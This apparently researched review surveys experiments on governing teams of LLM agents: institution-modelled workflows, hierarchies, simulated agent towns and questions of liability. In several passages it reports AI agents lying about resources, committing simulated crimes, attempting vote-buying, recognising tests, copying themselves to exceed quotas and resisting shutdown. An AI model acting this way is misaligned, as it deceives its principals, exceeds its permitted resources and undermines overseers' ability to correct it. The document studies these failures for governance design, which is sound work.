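The experiments on constitutions, federations, markets and juries used different tasks and measures, so we can't rank the forms by comparing their scores. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) came closest to a direct comparison. It modeled teams of agents on seven historical institutions and gave every team the same tasks.

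### Seven institutions as workflows

Fei and colleagues reduced the institutions to four patterns for passing work between agents. In a pipeline, each stage hands its result to the next. A gated pipeline adds review stages that can reject work or send it back. In an autonomous cluster, a coordinator splits the task among several agents working in parallel, and a later stage collects the results. In the consensus pattern, one agent makes a proposal and others vote on it.

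| Institution | Pattern | Agents | Stages | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin–Han China | Pipeline | 5 | 5 | A separate monitor |
| Soviet party-state | Pipeline | 5 | 6 | None |
| Mongol Empire | Pipeline | 6 | 7 | None |
| Tang China | Gated pipeline | 10 | 6 | One gate, then six parallel ministries |
| US federal government | Gated pipeline | 8 | 9 | Five gates |
| Edo Japan | Autonomous cluster | 8 | 5 | Four parallel agents and a monitor |
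| Classical Athens | Consensus | 10 | 5 | Seven voters |

The Tang design is modeled on the government of China's Tang dynasty (618 to 907). One agent drafts a plan, and a gate called the Menxia approves it or returns it for revision. Six ministries then carry out the approved plan in parallel. In the Athenian design, seven voters with fixed outlooks, such as fiscal conservative or civil libertarian, decide by simple majority.

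The teams ran on three models and two benchmarks. PinchBench has 23 office tasks, such as managing a calendar, drafting email and summarising data. ClaweBench has 104 longer tasks that need several steps and tools. Both give partial credit, and the table shows average scores as percentages.

| | PinchBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClaweBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
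|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin–Han | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | **49.8** | 55.0 | **25.4** |
| Soviet | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | **55.5** | 23.6 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | **67.3** | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang | **88.2** | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
| US federal | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | **87.7** | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
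| Athens | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

On PinchBench, a different institution scored highest with each model, and the Tang institution ranked first with MiniMax but last with Gemini. On ClaweBench, the gap between the best and worst scores was smaller, at 8 to 12 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that no form is best everywhere and that designers should match the form to the model and the task.

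Qin–Han, the plainest design, did better than this conclusion suggests. This chain of five agents with a monitor was the only institution that beat the single agent in all six comparisons. On ClaweBench, all three pipelines beat the single agent by 2 to 8 points with every model.

### A gate that never approves

Fei and colleagues propose gate density, the number of review gates divided by the number of stages, as a predictor of overhead and of a failure they call a gate loop, in which a gate keeps rejecting work that the team can't improve. The Tang design has one gate in six stages, a density of 0.17, and the US design has five in nine, or 0.56.

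The clearest gate loop occurred when Tang ran on Kimi. The Menxia rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and in 18 of the 23 tasks the team reached the 32-step limit without an approved plan. The team averaged 26.7 steps and 89,000 tokens per task but scored 21.6%, about the same as one agent working alone. With MiniMax, the same design needed only 5.9 steps and had the highest score of all.

Gate density doesn't explain this failure. The US design has more than three times Tang's density, but it averaged only 6.7 steps on Kimi because a rejection ended the task instead of sending the work back. Only two of the seven designs have any gates, too few to establish a relationship. Where rejected work goes and whether the team can satisfy the reviewer seem to matter more.

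Ending a task after one rejection can leave many tasks with a score of zero. With MiniMax, the US design scored zero on 12 of 23 tasks, which Fei and colleagues attribute to its gates. Even lenient gates can block much of the work when placed in a row. If each of five gates independently passes 86% of the work that reaches it, only 47% gets through all five.

The software can force approval after a set number of rejections, although this evidently didn't stop the loops on Kimi. Forced approval may be acceptable for a gate that checks a report's style, but it would be dangerous for one that checks safety, because an agent could get anything approved by resubmitting it often enough. A safer design would pass the dispute to a different reviewer or a person after two or three rejections.

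### How far to trust the scores

Each score comes from one run. One PinchBench task is worth 4.3 points, so Tang's lead over Edo with MiniMax amounts to about one task. Repeated runs can differ by much more than that. *OpenClaw-Skill* (2026), a paper on training small models for this kind of work, reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 53.8% on the 23 tasks but scored 67.5% in its best run.

The comparison with a single agent is also weaker than it looks. The widely quoted gap of 57 points with MiniMax is between Tang and the single agent. The gap between the best and worst institutions with that model is 45 points, which is still large. (With Kimi and Gemini, the gaps of 59 and 61 points really are between institutions.)

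Kimi's solo score of 21.7% is suspiciously low. SuanNi's *PinchBench Reveals Real‑World Performance of LLMs on OpenClaw Tasks* lists the same model at 93.4% on the benchmark's leaderboard. Even Qwen3-4B, a very small model, averaged 31.8% in *OpenClaw-Skill*'s tests. Kimi alone also scored more than twice as high on the harder benchmark as on the easier one.

One possible reason is that Kimi stopped too early when it worked as a single agent. On PinchBench, it used about 4,000 tokens per task, compared with 9,000 for MiniMax and 241,000 for Gemini. If Kimi did stop early, an institution with several stages could raise the score by giving the model more turns, regardless of the powers assigned to each agent. With Gemini, where the single agent did much more work, five of the seven institutions scored lower than the single agent.

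A single agent has since scored higher on these tasks than any institution in the study, although the software around the models was different. The top model on the leaderboard in Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, which the makers of PinchBench maintain, averages 93.5% alone.

### Institutions, or workflows that bear their names

Fei and colleagues say they varied only the governance design within each model, but each design includes the number of agents, any monitor, the workflow, and prompts that give each agent a historical persona. A team told to act like Tang officials may write differently from one told to act like Soviet planners, even if both follow the same workflow. Running each workflow with neutral prompts would show how much the personas matter.

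The agents also share one goal, and none of them is hostile, so these tasks don't test whether a form of governance can cope with members who want different things or officials who abuse their powers, as a political institution must. Voters in the Athenian team gain nothing from a bad decision, and Edo agents can't withhold their work to get better terms. The Athenian design also leaves out selection by lot, so its scores don't measure how well sortition works.

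The study therefore compares workflows more than institutions. It is useful to a firm that wants its own five agents to finish a report, but much less useful to six firms that share a pool but don't trust one another with it.

### Hierarchy as the rival form

A firm that runs all its own agents also has the simpler option of putting one agent in charge. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a hierarchy modelled on a company. Three executive agents plan the work and choose the workers. A drafter then writes an answer, a reviewer checks it, and a specialist helps with difficult parts. Two more agents produce the final answer and check its format.

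In the flat version, the executives, workers and final-answer agent discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models, with the average tokens per question in brackets.

| Test | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue: combining facts from several paragraphs | 38.0 (2,687) | 48.4 (25,209) | 57.6 (12,046) |
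| MuSR: reasoning about long stories | 50.7 (1,328) | 69.0 (12,700) | 59.5 (5,994) |
| SQuAD 2.0: reading a passage, where some questions have no answer | 26.6 (425) | 31.1 (13,021) | 63.1 (3,318) |

Across all three models, the hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine comparisons, and both losses were on MuSR. It always used fewer tokens than the flat team, by 46% to 79%, but still used 4 to 22 times as many as a single agent.

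Part of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from declining to answer. On questions with no answer, the single agent always guessed and the flat team nearly always did, whereas the hierarchy declined 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Declining these questions is valuable, but the result doesn't show that authority was the cause, because the hierarchy also had a planning stage, different rounds of discussion and a separate final step, any of which could have helped.

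*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated the effect of authority much more carefully. Teams of agents wrote market reports on 43 gaming laptops from product details and customer reviews. In each team, a researcher, analyst, writer and critic worked in order, alongside a manager. Each laptop got one report from a flat team and one from a hierarchical team, with the same models in the same roles. The main difference was that the flat team's manager could only comment, while the hierarchical team's manager could order up to two revisions.

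| | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Tokens per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time per report | 210 seconds | 282 seconds |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The manager's power to order revisions increased token use by half and made the reports slightly worse. The hierarchical teams' first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports by every measure of the text, so the difference arose during revision. When told to revise, writers typically kept 88% of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical team's report was no worse than the flat team's.

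The differences in quality are small, and five language models did the scoring. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed with each other and showed no clear preference overall. Some of the hedging may also have been justified, since a careful writer should soften a claim that the reviews barely support. The evidence for the extra cost is stronger than the evidence for a difference in quality.

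### Why the two experiments disagree

"Flat" covers two very different arrangements here. Wang and colleagues' flat team held a long discussion among equals, while Agachan and colleagues' flat team passed the work down a line of agents once. A hierarchy uses fewer tokens than the discussion but more than the single pass.

Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when the manager can check the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. This fits SQuAD 2.0, where a reviewer can look for the answer in the passage. It fits MuSR less well, because the flat team won there with two of the three models even though those questions also have correct answers. But a reviewer without the answer key has to solve a murder mystery again to check a solution, so its opinion may be no better than the drafter's.

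A larger comparison supports matching the structure to the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested five arrangements in 260 configurations and gave each the same total computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Agents that exchanged messages directly did 9.2% better at searching the web. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

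Central checking also limited how much errors grew. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their output, but 4.4-fold under a coordinator. This safety gain may justify a hierarchy even where average scores barely improve.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. The PinchBench results fit this for two of the three models. With MiniMax, which scored 31% alone, every institution beat the single agent, and with Gemini, which scored 64%, most did worse. With Kimi, most institutions did worse even though the single agent scored only 22%. The threshold is a rough guide, since Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores.

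Agents may not need a designer to organise them. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of coordinating groups of 4 to 256 agents. Groups that chose their own roles beat designed hierarchies by 14%, provided the model was capable enough. All the agents worked towards one mission, so the result is not evidence that competing firms' agents would share out work fairly by themselves.

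### When a better model replaces the rules

If strong agents organise themselves, some governance may become unnecessary as models improve. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested this by comparing better rules with better models.

In one puzzle, 16 clue cards together ruled out all but one of 12 answers, but each agent saw only a few cards. The rules required every agent to record its clues, and only records that matched the cards went into a shared table. With these rules, a team using an 8-billion-parameter model beat a team using a 70-billion-parameter model by 58 percentage points. The larger model reasoned better, but its agents did not have all the clues in one place.

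Han then tested three stronger models on other tasks, where all the information was available but needed organising. The rules did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot. Each test had only ten paired trials, but the result makes sense, because a rule to use the latest record does not help a model that already does so.

Rules against dishonesty should last longer, because a better model can get better at serving its owner without becoming fairer to rivals. In Han's simulation of agents that sometimes lied for private gain, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Penalties of any size had no effect when the auditor couldn't recognise a false report. Han also gave real language models a chance to misreport, but they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, so the simulation's deterrence results remain untested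 on them.

Designers should therefore expect to remove some coordination rules as models improve, while keeping those that protect members from one another.

### Putting one form inside another

A system can also use several forms together. *AgentCity* (2026), for instance, combines a constitution with bidding for tasks and panels of people. Nesting small groups in a larger federation can keep each small group within the size limits that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues derived for honest leadership.

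Nathan Schneider has tried to make such combinations easy to build for online communities, where administrators usually hold nearly all the power. In his approach, called modular politics, software holds the administrator's powers and members plug in modules that control how the group uses those powers. A group could add a referendum module to remove an administrator, or a sortition module that sends every new policy to a random set of members. Modules can also contain other modules.

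Combining forms of governance proved hard in practice. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider reports that members find ways around clear rules, and that complicated combinations return power to the technical experts who understand them. He now reluctantly leans towards giving the administrator's powers to an AI agent that follows a constitution in plain language. The constitution could still require votes or let a large majority overrule the agent.

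A plain-language constitution would be much easier for members to write, but it would give the agent administering it a lot of discretion. In Rehm's fishery, adding one sentence to a prompt greatly changed how agents voted, and a member might sway an administrator agent in the same way. For the shared pool, an agent could explain the rules and draft changes, while ordinary software enforced the quotas.

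*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers a checklist for deciding which institutions a society of agents needs. The checklist comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must perform four functions. The right-hand column shows how the pool might perform each one.

| Function | What it involves | In the shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Getting and distributing resources | An auction for computing time |
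| Goal attainment | Choosing common goals and acting on them | Delegates vote on quotas |
| Integration | Coordinating members and settling conflicts | A random panel hears disputes |
| Latency | Preserving core values over time | A constitution and an entry test |

Ruan divides each of the four functions into the same four again, which gives sixteen cells, such as production, legislation and judicial interpretation. Each cell has four yes-or-no questions, 64 in all. When he applied them to the agents and services built around OpenClaw, he found evidence for at most about 12 of the 64 (19%), and he found that nothing coordinated the institutions that did exist.

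Ruan presents this as a design guide, not a falsifiable claim. A checklist can show that a group has no way to settle disputes, but not whether a dispute panel is fair or whether anyone has captured it. Six firms sharing a pool probably don't need an equivalent of Parsons's cell for kinship and socialisation.

Parsons's ordering of the functions is more practical because it suggests which institution should prevail in a conflict. Values limit rules, rules limit collective decisions, and those decisions limit economic activity. Suppose the pool has 600 hours a month and the constitution guarantees 60 to each of the six firms. That takes 360 hours, and if the delegates vote to keep another 60 in reserve, 180 are left to auction. If the auction came first, one firm could buy hours that the constitution had promised to another.

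### What added layers cost

Combining governance forms can weaken each of them. A guild's entry test makes a market safer by excluding bad agents, but it leaves fewer competitors. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, three patient sellers kept prices much higher than five did. A strict test that removed two of five sellers could therefore cost buyers more in higher prices than it saved them by preventing bad work.

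Each layer also takes computing time and may reject good work. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of bad work and wrongly rejects 10% of good work. If reviewers judge independently, three in a row would let through only 2.7% of bad work, but they would also reject 27% of good work. If all three run on one model and make the same mistakes, they would do no better than one reviewer and take three times the computing time. A new layer is therefore worth adding only when it checks something different. For example, a program could count hours, and a person could then judge whether an emergency was real.

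Few combinations have been tested in controlled experiments. The Cournot experiment combined a market with graduated sanctions, and the combination reduced collusion. Tang combined a gate with parallel ministries. No experiment seems to have nested several of the borrowed forms among agents with different owners, or removed one layer at a time to see which layers matter.

### Changing the form during a task

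Fei and colleagues suggest adding a layer that chooses a governance form for each task and changes it when, for example, a gate rejects too much work. *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (2026) likewise criticises systems that fix their structure at the start, because a task can change partway through.

*MANTA* (2026) describes a working method in which a planner chooses the number of agents, their roles and who talks to whom. After one round, an auditor looks for signs of trouble in how the agents worked together, without judging whether the answer is right. The system can then either finish or revise the structure, with only one revision allowed. This limit should prevent a version of the gate loop in which the team keeps reorganising and never does the work.

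Restructuring can also give agents powers they shouldn't have. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) presents a system that reorganises a running team when it detects an overloaded agent. It applies three safety conditions to every change. One prevents a new agent from getting permissions its parent lacked, and another guards against replacing a working agent with a worse one mid-task.

These methods suit a team with one owner. In the shared pool, a firm could gain from controlling changes to the form, just as it could from choosing the voting rule. During a shortage, a firm with plenty of credits would want an auction, while one with few would want equal quotas. The six firms should therefore agree in advance on what triggers a change and when it ends. For example, the pool could switch from the auction to equal quotas whenever less than a tenth of the month's computing time remains, and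 switch back when the next month begins.

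## Agent societies left to run for days or weeks

The six firms in the shared pool would need their rules to hold for months, but most experiments with agents last a few rounds or a single task. Longer runs can show whether agents still follow a rule after days of provocation. In 2024 the company Altera made an early attempt, Project Sid, with large groups of agents in the video game Minecraft. According to *Emergence World*, those agents took up specialised roles and spread a religion, but the run lasted only four hours.

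### Five towns under the same laws

The startup Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town had ten agents, the same jobs and starting laws, and more than 120 tools. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents needed credits to restore their energy, and they earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it.

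The starting constitution made voting a duty and held agents responsible for their past acts even if they changed their names. The agents' prompts and tool descriptions also prohibited violence, theft and arson. But the software let agents punch, steal and burn buildings, so these bans depended on agents obeying them, like the written ban in the Cournot experiment. Victims could file a complaint or propose a sanction.

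The table combines figures from the paper and from the company's web report on *Emergence World*. The crimes counted are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
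| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | Most votes of any town, with the most disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 0 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | None |

In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first day, and the victim hit back at once. About an hour later a third agent stole credits, and by the end of the day five agents had broken the law. The GPT-5-mini town had a low crime count, but its agents neglected their own survival and none of them voted on proposals, although the constitution required them to vote.

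The counts are not entirely reliable. The paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352. An agent called Flora is listed with 28 acts of arson in one part of the paper and 56 in another. Most gaps between the towns are too large for such errors to explain, but small differences mean little.

### What 98% approval measures

In the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democracy. But the company suspected that its agents were approving nearly everything without real debate, even though their prompts had told them not to.

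The voting rule may explain some of the agreement. A proposal needed support from seven of the ten agents, including its proposer, so it passed automatically after six more votes in favour. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped at about that point. If so, up to three agents could have opposed a law without voting. The approval rate would be better evidence of agreement if every agent had voted before the count closed.

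The number of laws is also a poor measure of their effect. On the first day, the Claude town adopted a tax on inactivity, a reputation system and a rule that research claims must be testable, but the researchers did not measure whether agents complied with its laws. In the mixed town, agents approved the creation of a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome, but Lux never appeared, which suggests that a legislature needs someone to check that its decisions have taken effect.

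### Lies in the town without crime

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Agents told others that they had run out of credits and would soon shut down, when the credit ledger showed they still had some. The researchers confirmed 18 such messages, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. Agents often sent the same plea to several others, so there were far fewer separate episodes.

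These lies are probably the best argument for long runs. The researchers used a language model to search every action for violations, and it flagged none in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a one-week test would have found no crime or deception. *Emergence World* suggests that the first week may be enough to predict how a town turns out, which seems true of the crime counts but not of the lies.

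The search also made many mistakes. It flagged 28 actions in the mixed town as deceptive, but the researchers could confirm only 12 when they checked the records. It sometimes flagged agents for truthfully reporting a theft or a fire. A monitor that punished agents on such evidence would discourage them from reporting crimes.

Agents also tried to buy votes, though they rarely succeeded. The Grok town alone had about 25 offers, but the researchers could confirm only two trades across all five towns. One was an exchange of votes, and in the other the recipient returned the money. This low success rate is not a reliable safeguard, because software that held the payment until the vote took place would make such deals much easier to complete.

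### Model, chance, role and institution

All five towns had the same institutions, so the comparison can't show whether a different constitution would have saved any of them. It is also limited as a test of the models. The researchers ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad outcome, but they reported only one representative run per town. They didn't publish the number of runs or how much the results varied, so it is hard to tell how much was due to chance. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's strongest, ran a version of Grok without reasoning, and warned against treating the results as a ranking. All four companies have since released newer models.

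The instructions encouraged some of the trouble. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do this, with a reminder that violence was a crime. The conflict mediator's role involved creating conflict, including physical confrontations. Staying peaceful despite these instructions is fairly good evidence of restraint, but violence is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in an ordinary job.

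In the mixed town, Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. The third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed only three, so the model alone doesn't explain the crimes. Each agent had one role and one model, so a single mixed town isn't enough to separate the effects of role and model.

The company also argues that agents pick up norms from their neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and the rate for the Grok town covers only the few days before all its agents died.

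The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. Kade committed all three, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library. This looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm. Crime in the town later levelled off. The paper attributes this to either saturation or growing restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died.

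Some readers drew much stronger conclusions. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, classed the Grok town's end as a harm to communities, "even if virtual". It also listed Gemini as a model that maintained order, although the Gemini town had the most crimes.

### 239 agents in a California village

Agents served real people in the Agent Village, an experiment at a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, in June 2026. The organisers at Edge Esmeralda (2026) had expected more than 500 visitors over the month, with about 150 at any time. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, an account by the organisers, reports that 239 agents took part. Each worked for one participant, recommending events, answering questions and negotiating introductions with other agents.

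The residents built several institutions themselves. One resident set up a forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution they could keep revising. The organisers describe no way of enforcing it, so it was probably closer to a discussion document than to binding law.

Residents created 82 AI representatives, called Sims, to decide how to spend a community fund, and gave each one a set of values. In each of ten rounds, the Sims estimated how much good different amounts of money would do for each proposal, and a program combined their estimates to allocate $1,000. The $10,000 went to projects including a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and filament for 3D printers.

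The residents did not confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. One owner said a Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", and another had to correct a vote. Two comments are too few to show how well the Sims represented people. The organisers concluded that such a system needs rules on identity, voting weight, conflicts of interest and appeals, as well as a way for people to approve or withdraw decisions made in their name.

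The village also ran into the shared-pool problem by accident when agents working for their own principals used up a common supply of credits. This could happen without any agent being disobedient or hostile. Together the agents processed 17.5 billion tokens, an average of about 73 million each. The organisers don't report which agents used the most or how they rationed what was left, which would have been the most useful details for designing a quota.

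People's attention ran short too. The agents found 9,688 possible introductions and proposed 572 of them to residents, who accepted 147. Negotiations that led to an accepted introduction typically took the agents 4.9 seconds, while the two people took a median of 20 hours to agree. After one talk, four or five people asked the same resident to meet. A quota on computing time wouldn't prevent this, because a message that takes an agent almost no computing time can take up a person's afternoon. Groups of agents may need a separate limit on how often they interrupt people.

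There was no comparison group, and the residents were unusually keen to experiment with technology. For the next village, the organisers want to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and mixed activities. They also want to compare a central coordinator, a layered system and direct dealing between agents. That would come much closer to testing forms of governance among agents with different principals.

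### A year of the AI Village

The longest of these projects is the AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how it began with four agents that had a shared goal, memory files and their own computers. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* lists tasks such as organising a park cleanup, doing research and competing to sell merchandise. The agents work for four hours each weekday and coordinate through a group chat.

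Over the 371 days, the agents ran for less than about 1,060 hours, which is equivalent to 44 days of continuous running. That upper limit assumes they worked four hours every weekday from the start, but they worked fewer hours at first.

On the project's first anniversary, the agents began raising money for Doctors Without Borders. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote on a forum that agents running on models from several companies were working on the campaign together. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) later reported on the same forum that they had raised $115 from three supporters by day 371. The posts alone don't show whether having two agents post to the same readers was a sensible division of labour or duplicated work. The agents called their total "confirmed", and the donations went through an outside website, so people can check the claim without trusting the agents.

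AI Digest has released more than a year of the agents' records to researchers, who could count how often agents repeat each other's work and how often one agent catches another's mistake before it spreads. But all the agents belong to one project, so researchers would learn little from these counts about agents whose owners compete.

### Whether the agents know it is a test

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models, given the instructions from these simulations, correctly guessed what was being tested in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the expected result.

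The second figure is much less certain than the first, because GPT-5.6 found steering in 72% of simulations and Gemini 3.7 in 27%, and the models agreed only moderately with human judges. But the auditors also reran five experiments, and some results changed a lot. In a study of fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

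The audit is about claims that simulated societies behave like human ones, and its principles explicitly do not apply to studies of machine groups in their own right. Anyone governing agents needs to know whether they would behave the same way outside the test, regardless of whether they behave like people. An agent that recognises an experiment on cooperation may cooperate because it knows that is the expected answer, so a firm that relied on the result could find that the same agent cooperates less in real work.

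Long runs seem to have the advantage that models are less likely to recognise their purpose. In 17 of the 19 shared-resource and public-goods simulations that the auditors could assess, at least half of the models recognised the purpose, but this happened in only one of eight open-ended agent societies. However, the auditors classed five of those eight societies as steered by their prompts. Emergence AI's towns are similar, in that their open-ended life is hard to recognise as a standard experiment, but their prompts pushed agents towards conflict.

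Researchers also make more choices that could affect the result when simulations are open-ended. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) mentions choices about how agents communicate, what they remember and how the platform responds to them. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that stronger claims need wider checks on such choices. Long runs need more checks than short games but take longer to repeat.

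### Simulation as a trial ground

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes that simulations can be cheaper than experiments on people, raise fewer ethical problems and let researchers try many scenarios. This case for simulation is stronger for AI agents than for people, because designers can test the same software they plan to deploy. *Emergence World* adds that its platform can stage attacks, shortages and rogue agents, which designers would not want to try first on a working system.

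One run can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Suppose a set of rules fails in one run out of ten. Five runs would all finish without a failure 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single peaceful run is therefore weak evidence that the rules are safe.

The six firms could copy their thirty agents and give the copies a simulated month of jobs. They would run that month many times under an auction and many times under equal quotas, with the same models and prompts, then repeat the comparison with other models. Some runs should include a shortage or a cheating firm late in the month, since agents that follow the rules in the first week may break them in the third. The prompts should be the ones the firms actually use, without hints about cooperation or conflict. After the first real month, the firms could compare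 the meter's readings with the trial runs. If the two differed greatly, the firms should stop relying on the simulation until they knew why.

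## Who answers when a governed group of agents does harm

Trial runs will miss some failures, so the six firms also need to know who pays when one causes harm. Suppose the pool holds 600 hours of computing time a month and caps each registered agent at 20. One evening, an agent belonging to firm A starts a large job, registers ten copies of itself and uses the last 120 hours. Firm B's agents, which sort urgent scans for a hospital outside the pool, stall overnight, and the hospital pays $40,000 to have the scans read elsewhere.

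To recover that money, the hospital needs a record of what happened, a link from the record to a person or company, a judgement on who was at fault, a remedy, and an appeal if the judgement is wrong.

### From the meter to the bill

The scheduler's log shows which cryptographic key signed each request. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain how to make such a log traceable. An owner gives a lead agent a master key, and the lead agent issues limited tokens to its helpers, for example one that allows purchases of up to $100. Investigators can trace any action from its token to the master key and its owner, but they can't tell from this trail whether someone had stolen the key.

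*Law at the Speed of AI* lists six questions the law has to settle: who the agent acted for, whether it had authority, whether that person or company had the legal capacity to act, what rights and duties followed, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for how much. It calls the lack of quick answers the "legal attribution gap". Some banks already block outside agents from customers' accounts, which a former Morgan Stanley executive attributes to the lack of agreed standards for checking what a customer authorised and who is liable.

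This case is hard to judge because none of A's agents used more than 20 hours. The quota was breached only if the original agent and its ten copies count as one agent, or if the quota applies to the firm as a whole.

The pool can take 120 hours out of A's next allocation as a remedy, but that doesn't compensate the hospital. The hospital never signed the pool's agreement, and *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that a contract between members leaves harm to outsiders to the general law. The hospital's simplest claim may be against B, which did nothing wrong but had promised to sort the scans. B would then have to recover the money from A.

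Both sides may want to appeal. A might dispute the meter reading, and the hospital might dispute a finding that nobody was at fault. The pool therefore has to hear appeals from outsiders and keep its records after the agents involved have gone.

### Where each form breaks the chain

The overdraw could come about differently under each form of governance, and the hospital would then meet a different obstacle.

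| Form | How the overdraw might happen | Where the chain breaks | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The firms had voted to let agents register copies | Each firm says the rule would have passed without it | Fix each firm's share of any damages in advance |
| Federation | The operator waived A's quota | Only the operator can see why | Other firms hold copies of the log and the reasons |
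| Market | A bought hours that the seller had already sold to B | The seller's account is empty and has no known owner | Verify sellers and hold payment until the hours arrive |
| Guild | The guild had certified A's agent | The members who admitted it also judge the complaint | An outside examiner |
| Sortition | A random panel had granted A an emergency exemption | The panel no longer exists when the hospital complains | The pool answers for its panels and keeps their reasons |

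The more votes a harmful rule gets, the easier it is for each supporter to say that its own vote made no difference. If a rule needs four of six votes and passes by 4 to 2, any of the four supporters could have stopped it. If it passes by 5 to 1, none of the five could have stopped it alone. AgentCity charges penalties to an agent's human owner, which works well when the agent has botched a task but less well when it was one of many that voted for a bad law. It would be simpler for the pool to pay together and divide the bill by a formula.

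The usual protections for members also do little for the hospital. A firm that distrusts the operator can threaten to leave the pool, but the hospital has no such leverage because it isn't a member. A guild's common bond could pay the hospital, but only if members admit a breach that would cost them money.

### One offender or eleven

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which a household lets an AI assistant improve its slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source helpers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. By then the helpers no longer exist, nobody recognises the agent that approved the route, and it is hard to say even how many agents took part.

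The pool has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it suspends A's original agent, the ten copies can finish the job. If A merges the copies' notes into a new agent, it is unclear whether that agent inherits their record. A can also wipe an agent's memory, replace its model, or register it again under another name.

These tricks make punishment unreliable. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets her way, Anna will willingly take the blame while Betty carries on. A penalty therefore has to cover all the agents that share a goal. Researchers can't yet read an agent's goals reliably, so they have to infer them from its behaviour.

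In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt also said that the machine held their only copy. Suspending one copy of an agent may therefore have less effect on its behaviour if other copies keep running.

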